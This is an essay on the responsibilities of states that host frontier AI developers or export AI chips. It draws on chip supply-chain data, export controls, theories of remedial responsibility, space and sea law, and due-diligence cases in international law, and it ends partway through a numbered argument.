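# Responsibilities of States That Host Frontier AI Developers or Export Advanced AI Chips

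## Where frontier models and AI chips come from, and which states have a hold on them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Making and running one usually involves several countries. Suppose a US company develops such a model. The model runs in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), on chips that another US company designed and a Taiwanese company made. A man in Brazil pays for access over the internet and uses the model to break into a hospital's computers. Which of the four governments could have prevented the break-in?

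In this story, the United States is the host state, meaning the state with legal authority over a company that develops frontier models because the company is based or does its development there. The United States and Taiwan are both exporting states, meaning their laws control the sale abroad of advanced AI chips, or of the designs, memory and machines needed to make them. The UAE is the data-centre state because the chips that run the model are on its territory, regardless of who owns the chips or the model. Brazil has none of these roles. It can prosecute the man if it finds him, but it had no say over the model, the chips or the data centre.

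### Training a model and running it

A frontier model is a very long list of numbers called weights. At first the numbers are random and the model produces nonsense. During training, a program feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data, measures how far off each prediction was, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions the model predicts well, and the developer saves the weights to a file. Anyone who has the file and suitable software and chips can run the model, using the weights to calculate an answer to a question.

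Developers need many chips to train a frontier model because training takes so much computation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100, a widely used AI chip from the US company Nvidia, performs at most roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. One chip would need 2 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 600 years. Twenty thousand chips would need about twelve days at that ideal rate, and in practice a few times longer.

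Frontier projects now use tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. An H100 chip cost $34,000 at its release, so 100,000 of them would cost $3.4 billion at that price, excluding buildings and electricity. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate that 40% of the growth in training compute (the processing power used to train a model) comes from using more chips, about 27% from higher-performance chips, and 33% from longer training. The number of chips a country allows to be exported therefore matters, as well as how advanced they are.

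Running a model takes far less arithmetic per answer than training it, but the weights have to stay in the chips' memory the whole time. The largest models with published sizes have stayed near one trillion weights for three years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), though the leading US companies have stopped publishing theirs. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one copy of the model needs thirteen chips, and a service with millions of users runs many copies at once.

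AI chips are easier to trace than model weights because they are heavy, expensive and use a lot of power, while weights can be copied as easily as any other file. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* gives this difference as the reason governments that want some control over AI have turned to hardware.

### The chain that produces an AI chip

An AI chip does far more multiplications and additions at once than an ordinary processor. Making one takes companies in at least four countries.

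The American companies Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips and send the designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, although it has begun production in the United States. It needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to etch the smallest features, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds them. Japanese companies supply other machines for the factories. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that is their most expensive component. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of this memory, and TSMC packages it with the processor.

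So a few companies could each block the whole supply. Nvidia's chips alone made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. In 2024, Belfield compared the AI supply chain with the nuclear trade. Many steps in the AI chain had between one and three manufacturers, while each nuclear item under international export control had between 6 and 59 worldwide. Judging by the figures for TSMC and ASML, the comparison still holds.

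China is the only country with a serious alternative to the main AI chip supply chain. Huawei designs its own chips and has them made elsewhere because US controls cut it off from TSMC. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this share could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. If that is right, foreign memory makers have nearly as strong a hold on China's progress as TSMC has.

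### The main states and their roles

The table below shows each state's role. The counts of notable models are for 2025 and come from Stanford HAI. The shares of compute installed since 2022 come from Epoch AI. The information on export powers comes from *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, an early 2025 survey by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Some US rules have changed since then.

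| State | Role | What it has | What it could block by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Host, exporting and data-centre state | 50 notable models; most chip designs, some memory; 72% of AI compute | Foreigners' access to a model; exports of chips, including many made abroad |
| China | Host and data-centre state, with chips of its own | 30 notable models; Huawei's chips; about 10% of AI compute | Work by its own companies; exports for any use that it thinks a danger to its security or interests |
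| France | Host state | 1 notable model; home of the developer Mistral AI | Work by companies on its soil; exports that it restricts on public-security grounds |
| United Kingdom | Host state | 1 notable model; headquarters of Google DeepMind | Work by companies on its soil, foreign-owned ones included |
| Taiwan | Exporting state | Manufacture of nearly all leading-edge AI chips | Exports on its control list; help from its citizens and companies to China's chip industry |
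| South Korea | Exporting state, and a minor host | Most high-bandwidth memory; 5 notable models | Exports on its control list; transfers of industrial technology |
| Netherlands | Exporting state | All extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Exports of advanced chip-making machines |
| Japan | Exporting state | Other chip-making machines | Exports of 23 types of chip-making equipment |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Data-centre states | Large sites under construction, with US chips | Building, renting and running data centres on their soil |
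| Malaysia | Data-centre state | Data centres, several large ones still at the planning stage | The same, and the shipment of servers onward |

Epoch AI picks notable models by hand, for historical significance or citations as well as performance, so many of them fall well short of the frontier. Three companies (OpenAI, Google and Alibaba) released 42 of the 95 for 2025. Training compute is a better measure of who leads, and it shows even greater concentration. Dror Poleg charts the same database by compute on his site Old/New and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The gap between the two countries is less certain. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the best US model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, but that was before Anthropic, a US developer, released the more capable models it was offering by June.

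The UK's count of one model understates its position, because Google DeepMind does much of its development in London. The British government has legal authority over that work and the US government has authority over the parent company, so one developer can have two host states. The United States has all three roles, each on a far larger scale than any other state.

Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Most frontier developers own none of the chips they use and rent from companies such as these, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, as Epoch AI argued in May 2026. Restricting chips therefore also restricts much other AI work, which is one drawback of using chip controls to regulate frontier models.

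### The Gulf states and Malaysia

A US decision made the Gulf states candidates for large-scale AI. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each (Soliman, 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). The UAE's ambassador announced the first delivery in May 2026. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026), approval had depended on security assurances, and the US and UAE governments oversee the safeguards together, so the United States kept some hold on the chips after export.

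Thirty-five thousand chips is at the low end of what a frontier project uses, but a campus planned in Abu Dhabi is to reach 5 gigawatts, the same power that Belfield expected a single frontier training run to need by 2030. At that size, companies could train frontier models in the UAE as well as run them. It is hard to tell how far the work has got. In October 2026, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* described the first 200 megawatts as almost finished, while Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) found progress unclear. Both report that Iran struck Amazon data centres in the region during this year's Gulf war. The data-centre state is responsible for physically protecting the sites, which an export licence cannot do.

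Less is known about Malaysia. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists it among countries with planned data centres of several hundred megawatts, and The Asset's *AI rewires trade*, reporting figures from the insurer Allianz Trade, puts its share of world trade in AI-related goods at 4%. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap is grounds for suspicion but not proof of smuggling.

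Smuggling may not be necessary. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many of the largest systems are available remotely, so a machine's location does not determine who uses it. Lennart Heim, who researches compute governance, made the same point about Malaysia in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, saying that a company barred from buying chips can use someone else's remotely.

### What each government could have stopped

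US export law reaches furthest. It covers listed goods, named buyers, particular uses and the services of US citizens. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, it also covers goods that foreigners make abroad with US technology. By CSIS's reading, the December 2024 version of the rule treated practically every chip in the world as American for some purposes, and Washington used it to restrict sales of memory chips from South Korea.

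None of the allies that CSIS surveyed has an equivalent. In 2019, for example, Japan began to require individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Its law did not cover production abroad, so Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. Delayed enforcement can also undo a control. Japan and the Netherlands announced limits on chip-making machines in March 2023 but did not enforce them until July and September respectively. China's imports of such equipment for June and July rose from $2.9 billion in 2022 to $5 billion in 2023, most of it from those two countries.

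In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for every customer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic said that the government was worried about a way around the safeguards on certain cybersecurity tasks, and described the problem as narrow. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known US use of export control authorities of this kind. Fable 5 was available again by July. The order showed that a host state can stop a frontier model in use around the world within a day.

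In the hospital case, the United States had the most chances to intervene. It could have kept the model from foreign users or refused the licence for the chips. Taiwan could also have withheld the chips, but it would have had to decide long before anyone knew what they would run. Epoch AI finds a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. The UAE could have switched off the machines if someone had told it what they were running. Brazil could have acted only on the man and his internet connection.

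A government's ability to block a step does not show that it owed it to anyone to try. Does a host or exporting state have a special duty, one that comes from its role or its relation to the risk and goes beyond what every state owes? If so, what does that duty require? And what is left of it once people can copy a model while the original stays where it was made?

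## What would make a state's duty special

*What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (Goodin, 1988) contrasts special duties, such as a doctor's duties to her patients, with the general duties that people owe to anyone. Discussions of states often mix these with responsibility for breaking a duty and liability to pay for harm. A few variations on the story of the Brazilian hospital show how these four ideas differ.

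- Suppose the Brazilian police learn that a gang in São Paulo is using a model to break into hospitals in Portugal. Brazil has a general duty to try to stop the gang, as any state would, although it hosts no frontier developer.
- Suppose a host state has to make sure that its developers test each model before release. That would be a special duty. A state with no developers to supervise could not owe it.
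- Suppose the host state has that duty and ignores it, and the gang uses an untested model. The host state is then responsible for a breach. It has to answer for its own failure to supervise, but not for the break-in as if its officials had carried it out.
- Suppose host states sign a treaty promising to pay for any damage that someone does to a hospital with one of their models. A host state would then be liable even if the company had tested the model thoroughly and the government had made no mistake. No such treaty exists for AI.

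The general duty is already demanding when harm crosses a border. Goodin reviewed the international law of his time and found that states must sometimes treat foreigners more carefully than their own citizens. A government may let a factory's fumes harm people at home, or put a low cap on what a manufacturer pays victims there, but it may not do either when the victims are abroad. If Goodin is right, a government that accepts some risk from AI on behalf of its own citizens cannot accept the same risk on behalf of people in other countries.

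Who should pay after harm occurs is less clear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that research on responsible AI has concentrated on prevention and neglected compensation, especially for harm that crosses borders. In one of Tran's examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open model from a US developer, such as Meta's Llama. If the chatbot gives people wrong health information, the local company's liability is fairly clear, but the law has not settled whether the US developer owes anything. A claim against the US government would need an even stronger argument, because the government is further removed from the patient than the developer is.

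### Four possible grounds

Much of the philosophical work on this question uses the political philosopher David Miller's theory of remedial responsibility, which starts from a bad situation and assigns responsibility for putting it right. *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent* (Iwaki 2024) contrasts it with theories that start from a past process and require those who caused it or gained from it to pay in proportion to what they caused or gained. In Miller's theory, an agent can be linked to the problem because it contributed to it, benefits from it or can solve it. Goodin's work adds control as another link. The worst harms that people fear from AI have not happened, so the question here is mostly who should prevent them.

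Three imagined states make it easier to compare the grounds:

- The host has a frontier developer on its territory. It has no law that would let officials inspect the company's models, and no staff who could do it.
- The chip seller is home to a company that makes memory for AI chips. It collects a lot of tax from the company and can refuse export licences, but it hosts no developer.
- The bystander is rich and has neither developers nor chip companies.

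#### Control

1. If only one state can prevent a serious harm to people elsewhere, at a cost it can bear, it has a special duty to try.
2. Usually only the host state can compel a developer to test a model, protect the weights or delay a release.
3. Some of these steps would prevent serious harm elsewhere.
4. So the host state has a special duty to make the developer take them.

The first premise comes from ordinary cases of rescue. Goodin imagines a drowning swimmer whom only one person can save. Everyone has a general duty to help people who are drowning, but here it falls on that one person. Goodin's earlier book *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), quoted in the blog post *The Vulnerability Principle*, gives a broader principle that special responsibilities arise to the extent that other people are especially vulnerable to, or dependent on, one's choices. He also applies it across borders.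 Patients in Brazil depend in this way on how carefully the US government supervises a company in California.

Although the host in the example cannot yet inspect its developer, it still has some control because it could pass a law and hire inspectors, which no other state can do for it. Its duty is therefore to obtain the power to inspect and then use it. This argument would fail only if the government could not fix its inability to inspect, for example if rebels held the region where the developer works.

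The chip seller controls one early step. But if another country makes the same memory, refusing to sell changes only who gets paid, and the first premise no longer applies. The bystander controls nothing, so it has no duty on this ground.

#### Contribution

1. Whoever helps to create a serious risk to others should help to reduce it, and to repair the harm if it comes.
2. A state helps to create the risk from frontier AI when it funds, supplies or permits the work without adequate conditions.
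3. So a state that does any of these things should help to reduce the risk and repair the harm.

Permission is the most doubtful item in the second premise. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, considers the view that a state becomes responsible for a factory's pollution merely by allowing it. He finds this view hard to apply to the distant past, because regimes and borders change and people may have had no say in what their government did. These difficulties matter less for frontier AI, because the states that permitted the work still exist, though citizens of an undemocratic host state could object that they never had a say.

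What a contributor knows also matters. Miller describes ten travellers who load their bags onto a single camel. No one traveller's bags would hurt it, but everyone can see that it will collapse under the whole load, so all ten share the responsibility. He does not think this example fits the early emitters of greenhouse gases, who knew little about the climate and could not foresee what later generations would do. The example fits AI better, because a government that approves a data centre or a chip sale today has heard the warnings and knows that other governments are doing the same.

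Even ignorance would not be a complete defence. In another of Miller's examples, a polluter has no reason to think his waste is harmful, and the lasting damage is discovered only later. Miller does not blame him but says he should still clean up or compensate. Miller allows exceptions where the causal link is very indirect or where the activity brought large benefits to the wider community, and a host state would probably claim both exceptions.

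Unlike the bystander, the host and the chip seller have both contributed, but it is much harder to say how much. Iwaki calls this the disentanglement problem and thinks it is next to impossible to work out each agent's share in a complex economic system. The same problem arises with AI chips, since most probably do not go to frontier developers and the seller may not know which ones do.

#### Benefit

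1. Whoever gains from an activity that puts others at risk should bear part of the cost of protecting them.
2. States with developers or chip companies gain taxes, jobs and strategic advantage from frontier AI.
3. People elsewhere bear some of the risk without receiving these gains.
4. So those states should bear part of the cost of protecting them.

The philosopher Henry Shue makes this kind of argument about the environment. By Iwaki's account, Shue holds that the populations of developed countries should bear environmental costs at least to the extent of the unfair advantage their countries took. Miller similarly argues that people who claim the benefits inherited from their nation's economic past should also accept the costs that come with them.

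The third premise is only partly true of AI, because people in other countries also use the models and benefit. Miller discusses a reply that goes back to John Locke, who thought it acceptable for some people to own all the land if those without land ended up better off overall. A host state could likewise say that access to good models makes up for the risk. This is a reasonable answer to someone who uses a model and occasionally gets bad advice, but a poor one to a patient who has never used a model and whose hospital has lost its records.

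If a state's duty depends on how much it gains, the chip seller owes the most, and the bystander owes a little because it gains as a customer. Oddly, a host whose developer makes losses and pays no tax gains little and so owes little, even though the model is just as dangerous as a profitable one would be.

#### Capacity

1. When several states could reduce a serious risk, the state with the greatest capacity to do so has a special duty to act.
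2. A particular state has the greatest capacity.
3. So that state has a special duty to act.

It is hard to define "capacity." The blog post *The Capacity to Aid* (2019) quotes Miller's objection that the word mixes how effectively someone can help with how much helping would burden them. The strongest swimmer on a beach may also be the most frightened, so a rescue would burden him more than anyone else. The post argues that this burden should not count as part of capacity. In its example, two people are equally able to save a child, but one is in a swimsuit and the other is in work clothes that the water will ruin. The post concludes that both have an equally strong obligation.

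A state's capacity can mean how effective its action would be or how little it would have to sacrifice, and for AI the two meanings point to different states. The host would be the most effective because it alone can compel the developer, though strict rules could drive away jobs and investment. In this sense, the argument from capacity adds little to the argument from control. A bystander state could fund safety research without much sacrifice but cannot compel any developer, so the second meaning mainly gives rich states a reason to pay.

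### Where the grounds disagree

| Ground | The host | The chip seller | The bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Must obtain the power to inspect, then use it | Has a duty only if buyers have no other supplier | Has no duty |
| Contribution | Owes more if it funded the work than if it only allowed it | Owes something, but its share is hard to measure | Has no duty |
| Benefit | May owe little if the developer makes losses | Owes the most | Owes a little, as a customer |
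| Capacity | Owes the most if capacity means effectiveness | Can pay and can refuse licences | Owes the most if capacity means low cost |

If a state's duty comes from control, the main duty falls on the host. If it comes from benefit, the main duty may fall on the chip seller, even though the chip seller never sees a model. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the duties have different content. Control is a good reason to make a state act, while contribution and benefit are better reasons to make it pay. For example, the chip seller could fund inspectors, but only the host can give them the right to enter the developer's offices.

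If capacity is measured by cost, a host that has never set up an inspectorate would owe less because it had done nothing, since inspection would be more expensive for it than for a host that already has one. Miller expects the opposite with emissions, where further cuts are more expensive for states that have already made some. In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Brooks makes the related objection that, under Miller's theory, a state could cause suffering elsewhere and still not have to remedy it. To avoid that result for AI, any duty a rich bystander has because it can pay should be in addition to the host's duty, not a replacement for it.

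Other states may not accept a special duty even if there is a good argument for it. In *Special Responsibilities* (2012), Mlada Bukovansky and colleagues study nuclear weapons, climate change and global finance, with particular attention to the United States. They argue that power alone does not give a state special responsibilities. States have to negotiate who holds them, and other states have to recognise the result as legitimate. On this view, a government could not take on special responsibility for the world's AI safety just by announcing it.

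Goodin has a similar view of appointment. On a crowded beach, hundreds of people trying to save the same swimmer would get in each other's way, so a lifeguard takes on the duty. The lifeguard got the job for being a good swimmer, but in Goodin's view the special duty comes entirely from the appointment. He thinks many special duties are likewise ways of dividing up duties that everyone has.

The system of states has come close to appointing host states to oversee AI developers, because it gives each state exclusive authority to enforce law on its own territory. Brazil, for example, may not send inspectors to California, however worried it is. The host's control is therefore more than luck, because other states have given up the power to protect themselves on the host's territory. This makes control the strongest of the four grounds for a duty to prevent harm.

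### Launching states and flag states

International law already gives some states extra duties because of their role. Rules on supplying nuclear material and arms place such duties on the states that sell them. The closest parallels for states that host AI developers are in space law and the law of the sea.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. They must authorise and continuously supervise the companies' activities. Article VII also makes states liable for damage caused by an object that they launch, that they have someone else launch, or that is launched from their territory or facility.

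The Liability Convention of 1972 uses the term "launching state" for all of these. If a space object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay even if nobody was at fault. If it damages another country's object in space, the launching state pays only if it or someone it is responsible for was at fault. If several states launch an object together, a victim's government can claim the full amount from any of them, and the launching states can divide the cost among themselves afterwards.

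In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, Cosmos 954, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up. Although the rule did not require proof of fault, it took three years of diplomacy before the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay 3 million.

In space law, control explains the duty to authorise and supervise, and contribution explains most of the liability. Benefit explains much less. A state that lends its launch site is liable even if it earns nothing, while a state whose factory sold the rocket engine does not become a launching state through that sale, however much it earned. But benefit may help to explain why the rules for damage on the ground differ from those for damage in space. Satellite operators all take part in the same risky business, whereas people on the ground are exposed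 to the risk without taking part. If the same rules applied to AI, the state hosting the developer would probably count as the equivalent of a launching state, the state hosting the data centre might, and the state exporting the chips would not.

A ship's flag state is the state that registers it and whose flag it flies. On the high seas, the flag state normally has exclusive jurisdiction over the ship. Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) requires it to exercise that jurisdiction effectively. It must keep a register of its ships and make sure that a qualified surveyor inspects each one before registration and at intervals afterwards. It must also make sure crews are trained, and hold an inquiry when an accident on the high seas kills foreigners or seriously damages the marine environment.

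A flag state's duties come almost entirely from its control over its ships. Many ships fly the flags of Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands although their owners live elsewhere and keep most of the profits. The flag state still has the duties because no other state has the authority on the high seas. It is responsible for its own failures to supervise, but it does not automatically pay for damage its ships cause. After a tanker spills oil, for example, a separate treaty generally makes the shipowner liable and requires insurance. A state can therefore have a duty to supervise without being liable for every accident, although under space law it has both.

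Many flag states lack enough surveyors of their own, so they authorise private organisations, called classification societies, to survey ships for them. A government without AI experts could authorise outside auditors in the same way, so a lack of experts is a weak excuse for not inspecting AI developers. The government would need to supervise those auditors, since a shipowner usually pays the classification society and can look for a more lenient one, and an AI developer might do the same.

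Neither set of rules imposes any duty concerning AI. States agreed to them by treaty, and the launching-state rules date from a time when governments carried out nearly all launches. But the rules show that states have been willing to accept special duties and liability for private activity when it was dangerous enough and they wanted it to go ahead.

### Objections

Companies train AI models, sell them and know most about them. This is a good reason to give companies duties, but it does not remove the state's. Space law grew out of a similar dispute over the roles of governments and companies. The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to let companies in. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty was a compromise that let companies take part if a state supervised them.

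Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, accepts that industry should write many of the technical standards for AI, because it can do so faster than legislators, but he does not think self-restraint is enough to preserve bans on the most dangerous kinds of AI. Supporters of self-regulation often cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits for recombinant DNA experiments. Chesterman points out that almost all of those biologists worked at public institutions, and that most of the leading researchers could attend a single meeting. AI companies compete with each other, and none can make a rival follow its rules.

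A company must also decide what to do when its government does nothing. Williams, in *Ranking Agents of Justice*, asks in what order different agents should act, and argues that capacity alone is too simple a basis for deciding. A developer in a state with no inspection law should clearly test its models anyway. The state would still be failing in its duty, because it would have no way of knowing whether the tests were any good.

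Another objection is that a duty on host states punishes success. Miller takes this complaint seriously when discussing climate change. He rejects proposals that charge countries simply for being rich, since people who feel they earned their wealth will not see why they should pay more. He prefers a principle of equal sacrifice. Every society above a poverty line would give up the same amount of economic growth per person, even if some had to make much larger physical changes than others.

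Suppose that inspecting frontier developers costs $3.3 billion a year, and that only a host state of 300 million people and a bystander state of 30 million share the cost, equally per person. Each person would pay $10, so the host would pay $3 billion and the bystander $300 million, although all the inspectors work in the host. The host would have to do more than the bystander, but each of its citizens would pay no more. The objection is therefore fair against a duty that grows with national wealth, but weaker against a duty to supervise a dangerous activity, which a state can owe whether or not the activity makes money.

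Equal sacrifice may even be too generous to the leading states. Miller's critics complain that it rewards countries for their past emissions, because it starts from current levels and lets heavy emitters end up with larger quotas. Applied to AI, it would keep the leading states ahead. Miller replies that the aim is to make total emissions safe, not to equalise emissions between countries. That is a sensible reply if safety is the only concern, but countries that also object to the concentration of AI in two states would want more than equal sacrifice.

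The hardest objection comes from competition:

1. If the host makes its developers slow down, a rival state's developers will take the lead.
2. The rival state is less careful.
3. The world is in more danger when a less careful state leads.
4. So the host should not make its developers slow down.

Philosophers have discussed the related question of what an agent owes when others do not do their share. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, describes two camps. Peter Singer and Peter Unger hold that we must do considerably more when others do less, while J. L. Cohen, Liam Murphy and Miller find such principles unfair. Miller nevertheless thinks that each state must do its own full share of a fair climate agreement even if others break it, because if states only matched the average, each would lower the average for the rest until all did as little as the worst. When disaster is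 close, however, he thinks the states that have complied may have reason to do more.

Miller's argument assumes that states have agreed on what each owes. Governments have no such agreement on slowing frontier AI, so conditional restraint is easier to defend for AI than under the climate agreement he imagines. A host could offer to slow down if its rival does. It could also take a limited step first, wait for the rival to respond, and then go further, which Miller allows in some cases even where an agreement exists.

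The objection from competition is also about whether acting alone helps, not only whether it is fair. *Stepping in for the Polluters?* grants that it is unfair for some countries to make up for others, but denies that this settles the matter, and finds no good evidence that one country cutting emissions on its own is ineffective. Each ton of carbon a country avoids emitting usually helps a little, whereas the objection about AI is that acting alone makes things worse. If this is true, the host has a good reason not to slow down, regardless of fairness.

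The evidence for the first premise is mixed. By Stanford HAI's measure, the US lead over China was small in March 2026, so even a short delay could matter. But Huawei produces far less AI compute than Nvidia, which would make it hard for Chinese developers to get far ahead. No one knows how long a US pause would have to last before China took the lead.

The premise also does not apply to everything a host might have to do. Protecting model weights from theft helps a state keep its lead. Inspecting a developer or warning other governments about a dangerous flaw takes some time and money, but probably not enough to change who is ahead. The objection is strongest against a long halt to training, but a host could still have substantial duties even if it had no duty to halt.

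A government may also claim that its rival is less careful. Washington and Beijing can each say this about the other, but they cannot both be right. A government that relies on the claim needs some evidence about how careful its own developers are. The host in the example cannot get that evidence because it cannot inspect its developer.

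## The duty to stop private activity from harming other states

Control is the strongest moral ground for a special duty, and a long-standing rule of international law works in a similar way. A government must make a reasonable effort to stop people under its authority from harming other states, a standard lawyers call due diligence. The duty does not require the government to succeed, but a state can breach it even when the person who does the harm has no connection to the government.

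### The *Alabama*

In July 1862, during the American Civil War, a new ship left the River Mersey for what was supposed to be a trial run and did not return. The private shipyard John Laird and Sons had built it for an agent of the Confederacy, the southern states fighting the US government. Near the Azores, it took on guns that other ships had brought from Britain. Renamed the *Alabama*, it captured or burned more than sixty American merchant ships in two years.

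Britain was neutral in the war. US diplomats had been telling the British government about the ship for weeks and had sent sworn statements, but customs officials thought the evidence was too weak. The papers then went to a government lawyer who had fallen ill, and they lay unread for several days. On the day the ship left, his colleagues advised seizing it.

Under the Treaty of Washington (1871), Britain and the United States sent the American claims to five arbitrators in Geneva. The arbitrators had to apply the treaty's standard, which required a neutral government to use due diligence to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from fitting out a ship that the government had reasonable ground to believe would make war on a friendly state. In 1872 the tribunal found that Britain had failed to do this and awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold for the damage done by the *Alabama* and two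 other ships.

Britain argued that its own statutes had given it too little power to act, but the tribunal did not accept this as an excuse. It also held that a neutral government's diligence must be in proportion to the danger that a failure would create for the countries at war. However, it refused to make Britain pay for the longer war that the Americans blamed on the ships.

Despite its age, the case applies well to a state that hosts AI developers. A private company built the ship as part of a normally lawful trade, and people outside Britain used it to do harm thousands of kilometres away. Only the British government could have stopped the ship from leaving, since American officials had no authority in Liverpool. A host state that says it has no law for inspecting its developers is making the same excuse Britain made.

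The *Alabama* case differs from frontier AI in that Laird built the ship to order for one buyer, who wanted it for war, whereas a frontier model has millions of users, most of whom do nothing wrong. Britain agreed to let the arbitrators apply the treaty's standard but denied that it had been law in 1862. The award therefore illustrates the duty well but is weaker evidence that all states owed it.

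### How later cases developed the rule

*Due Diligence in International Law* (Ridings, 2025) traces the idea from the *Alabama* to the present. Penelope Ridings is leading a study of due diligence for the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly elects to codify and develop international law. She explains that lawyers in the late nineteenth century saw due diligence as a duty that came with sovereignty. A state that claimed exclusive authority over its territory had to protect other states' rights there.

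**Trail Smelter (1938 and 1941).** A Canadian company ran a smelter at Trail in British Columbia, a few kilometres from the US border. Its sulphur dioxide fumes damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada had already agreed to pay $350,000 for earlier damage, and an arbitral tribunal awarded a further $78,000. In its final decision, the tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Besides awarding compensation, the tribunal limited the smelter's emissions and required instruments to measure them. The case extended the duty to an ordinary business in peacetime.

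**Corfu Channel (1949).** In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Although nobody could prove who had laid the mines, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. Albania had been watching the channel closely, and its lookouts could hardly have missed the minelaying.

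UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), by the UN's disarmament research institute, draws two conditions from the judgment. The state must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action must have a real chance of preventing or reducing it. The court would not presume that Albania knew about the mines just because they were in its waters, but it let Britain rely on indirect evidence because a victim can rarely investigate on another state's territory. To gather evidence, Britain had swept the channel for mines without permission, and the court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty. Similarly, a state that suffers an AI-enabled attack could use indirect evidence of what the host state knew, but it could not break into the developer's computers to gather evidence.

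**Pulp Mills (2010).** Uruguay authorised two foreign companies to build pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina, and one of the mills opened. The ICJ found that Uruguay should have informed the two countries' joint river commission before giving permission. Argentina had not shown that the mill polluted the river beyond what their treaty allowed, so Uruguay paid no compensation and the mill stayed open. A state can therefore breach a procedural duty without any proven damage. The court also held that a state must pass suitable rules for private companies, enforce them and monitor the operators. If an industrial project could do significant environmental harm across a border, the state must have its effects assessed first.

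**The seabed advisory opinion (2011).** A company may mine the deep seabed only if a state sponsors it. Nauru, a small Pacific state, wanted to sponsor one but feared it could not pay for a serious accident. Its questions led the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to issue an advisory opinion. The chamber held that a sponsoring state must "do the utmost" to make the company comply. The state must have laws and enforce them, because a contract alone is not enough. The effort must be greater for riskier activities and must keep up with new knowledge. A state that has done all this does not have to pay if the company still causes damage.

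Nauru's position resembles that of a government that hosts a frontier developer but has no AI experts. The chamber held developing states to the same general standard as other states because it feared that companies would otherwise move to the states with the weakest rules, as AI companies could. However, the chamber was interpreting a treaty that makes sponsoring states responsible for ensuring compliance, and no treaty creates that role for AI.

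The General Assembly asked the ICJ what states owe each other in relation to greenhouse gas emissions, and the court gave its opinion in July 2025. Papadaki's *In a general manner* notes that the court took the question to include what states fail to do about private emitters under their jurisdiction or effective control. According to Ridings, the court held that a state can be responsible if it does not regulate how much private companies emit. What counts as reasonable effort depends on the state's capabilities, scientific information and international standards. But the test is objective, so a government cannot meet it just by sincerely believing it did enough.

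The court called the standard "stringent" but, as Ridings points out, did not explain what this requires that a lower standard would not. Its advisory opinion does not bind states, although governments and other courts usually give such opinions a lot of weight. For AI, the opinion is most useful for answering a government that claims private companies' conduct is not its concern.

### The argument for a host state

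These cases suggest the following argument that a host state has broken its duty in a particular incident:

1. A state may not knowingly let people use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states.
2. This rule covers private conduct over computer networks.
3. The AI conduct in question is of the kind that the rule covers.
4. The state knew about it, or should have known.
5. The state failed to take measures that were feasible for it.

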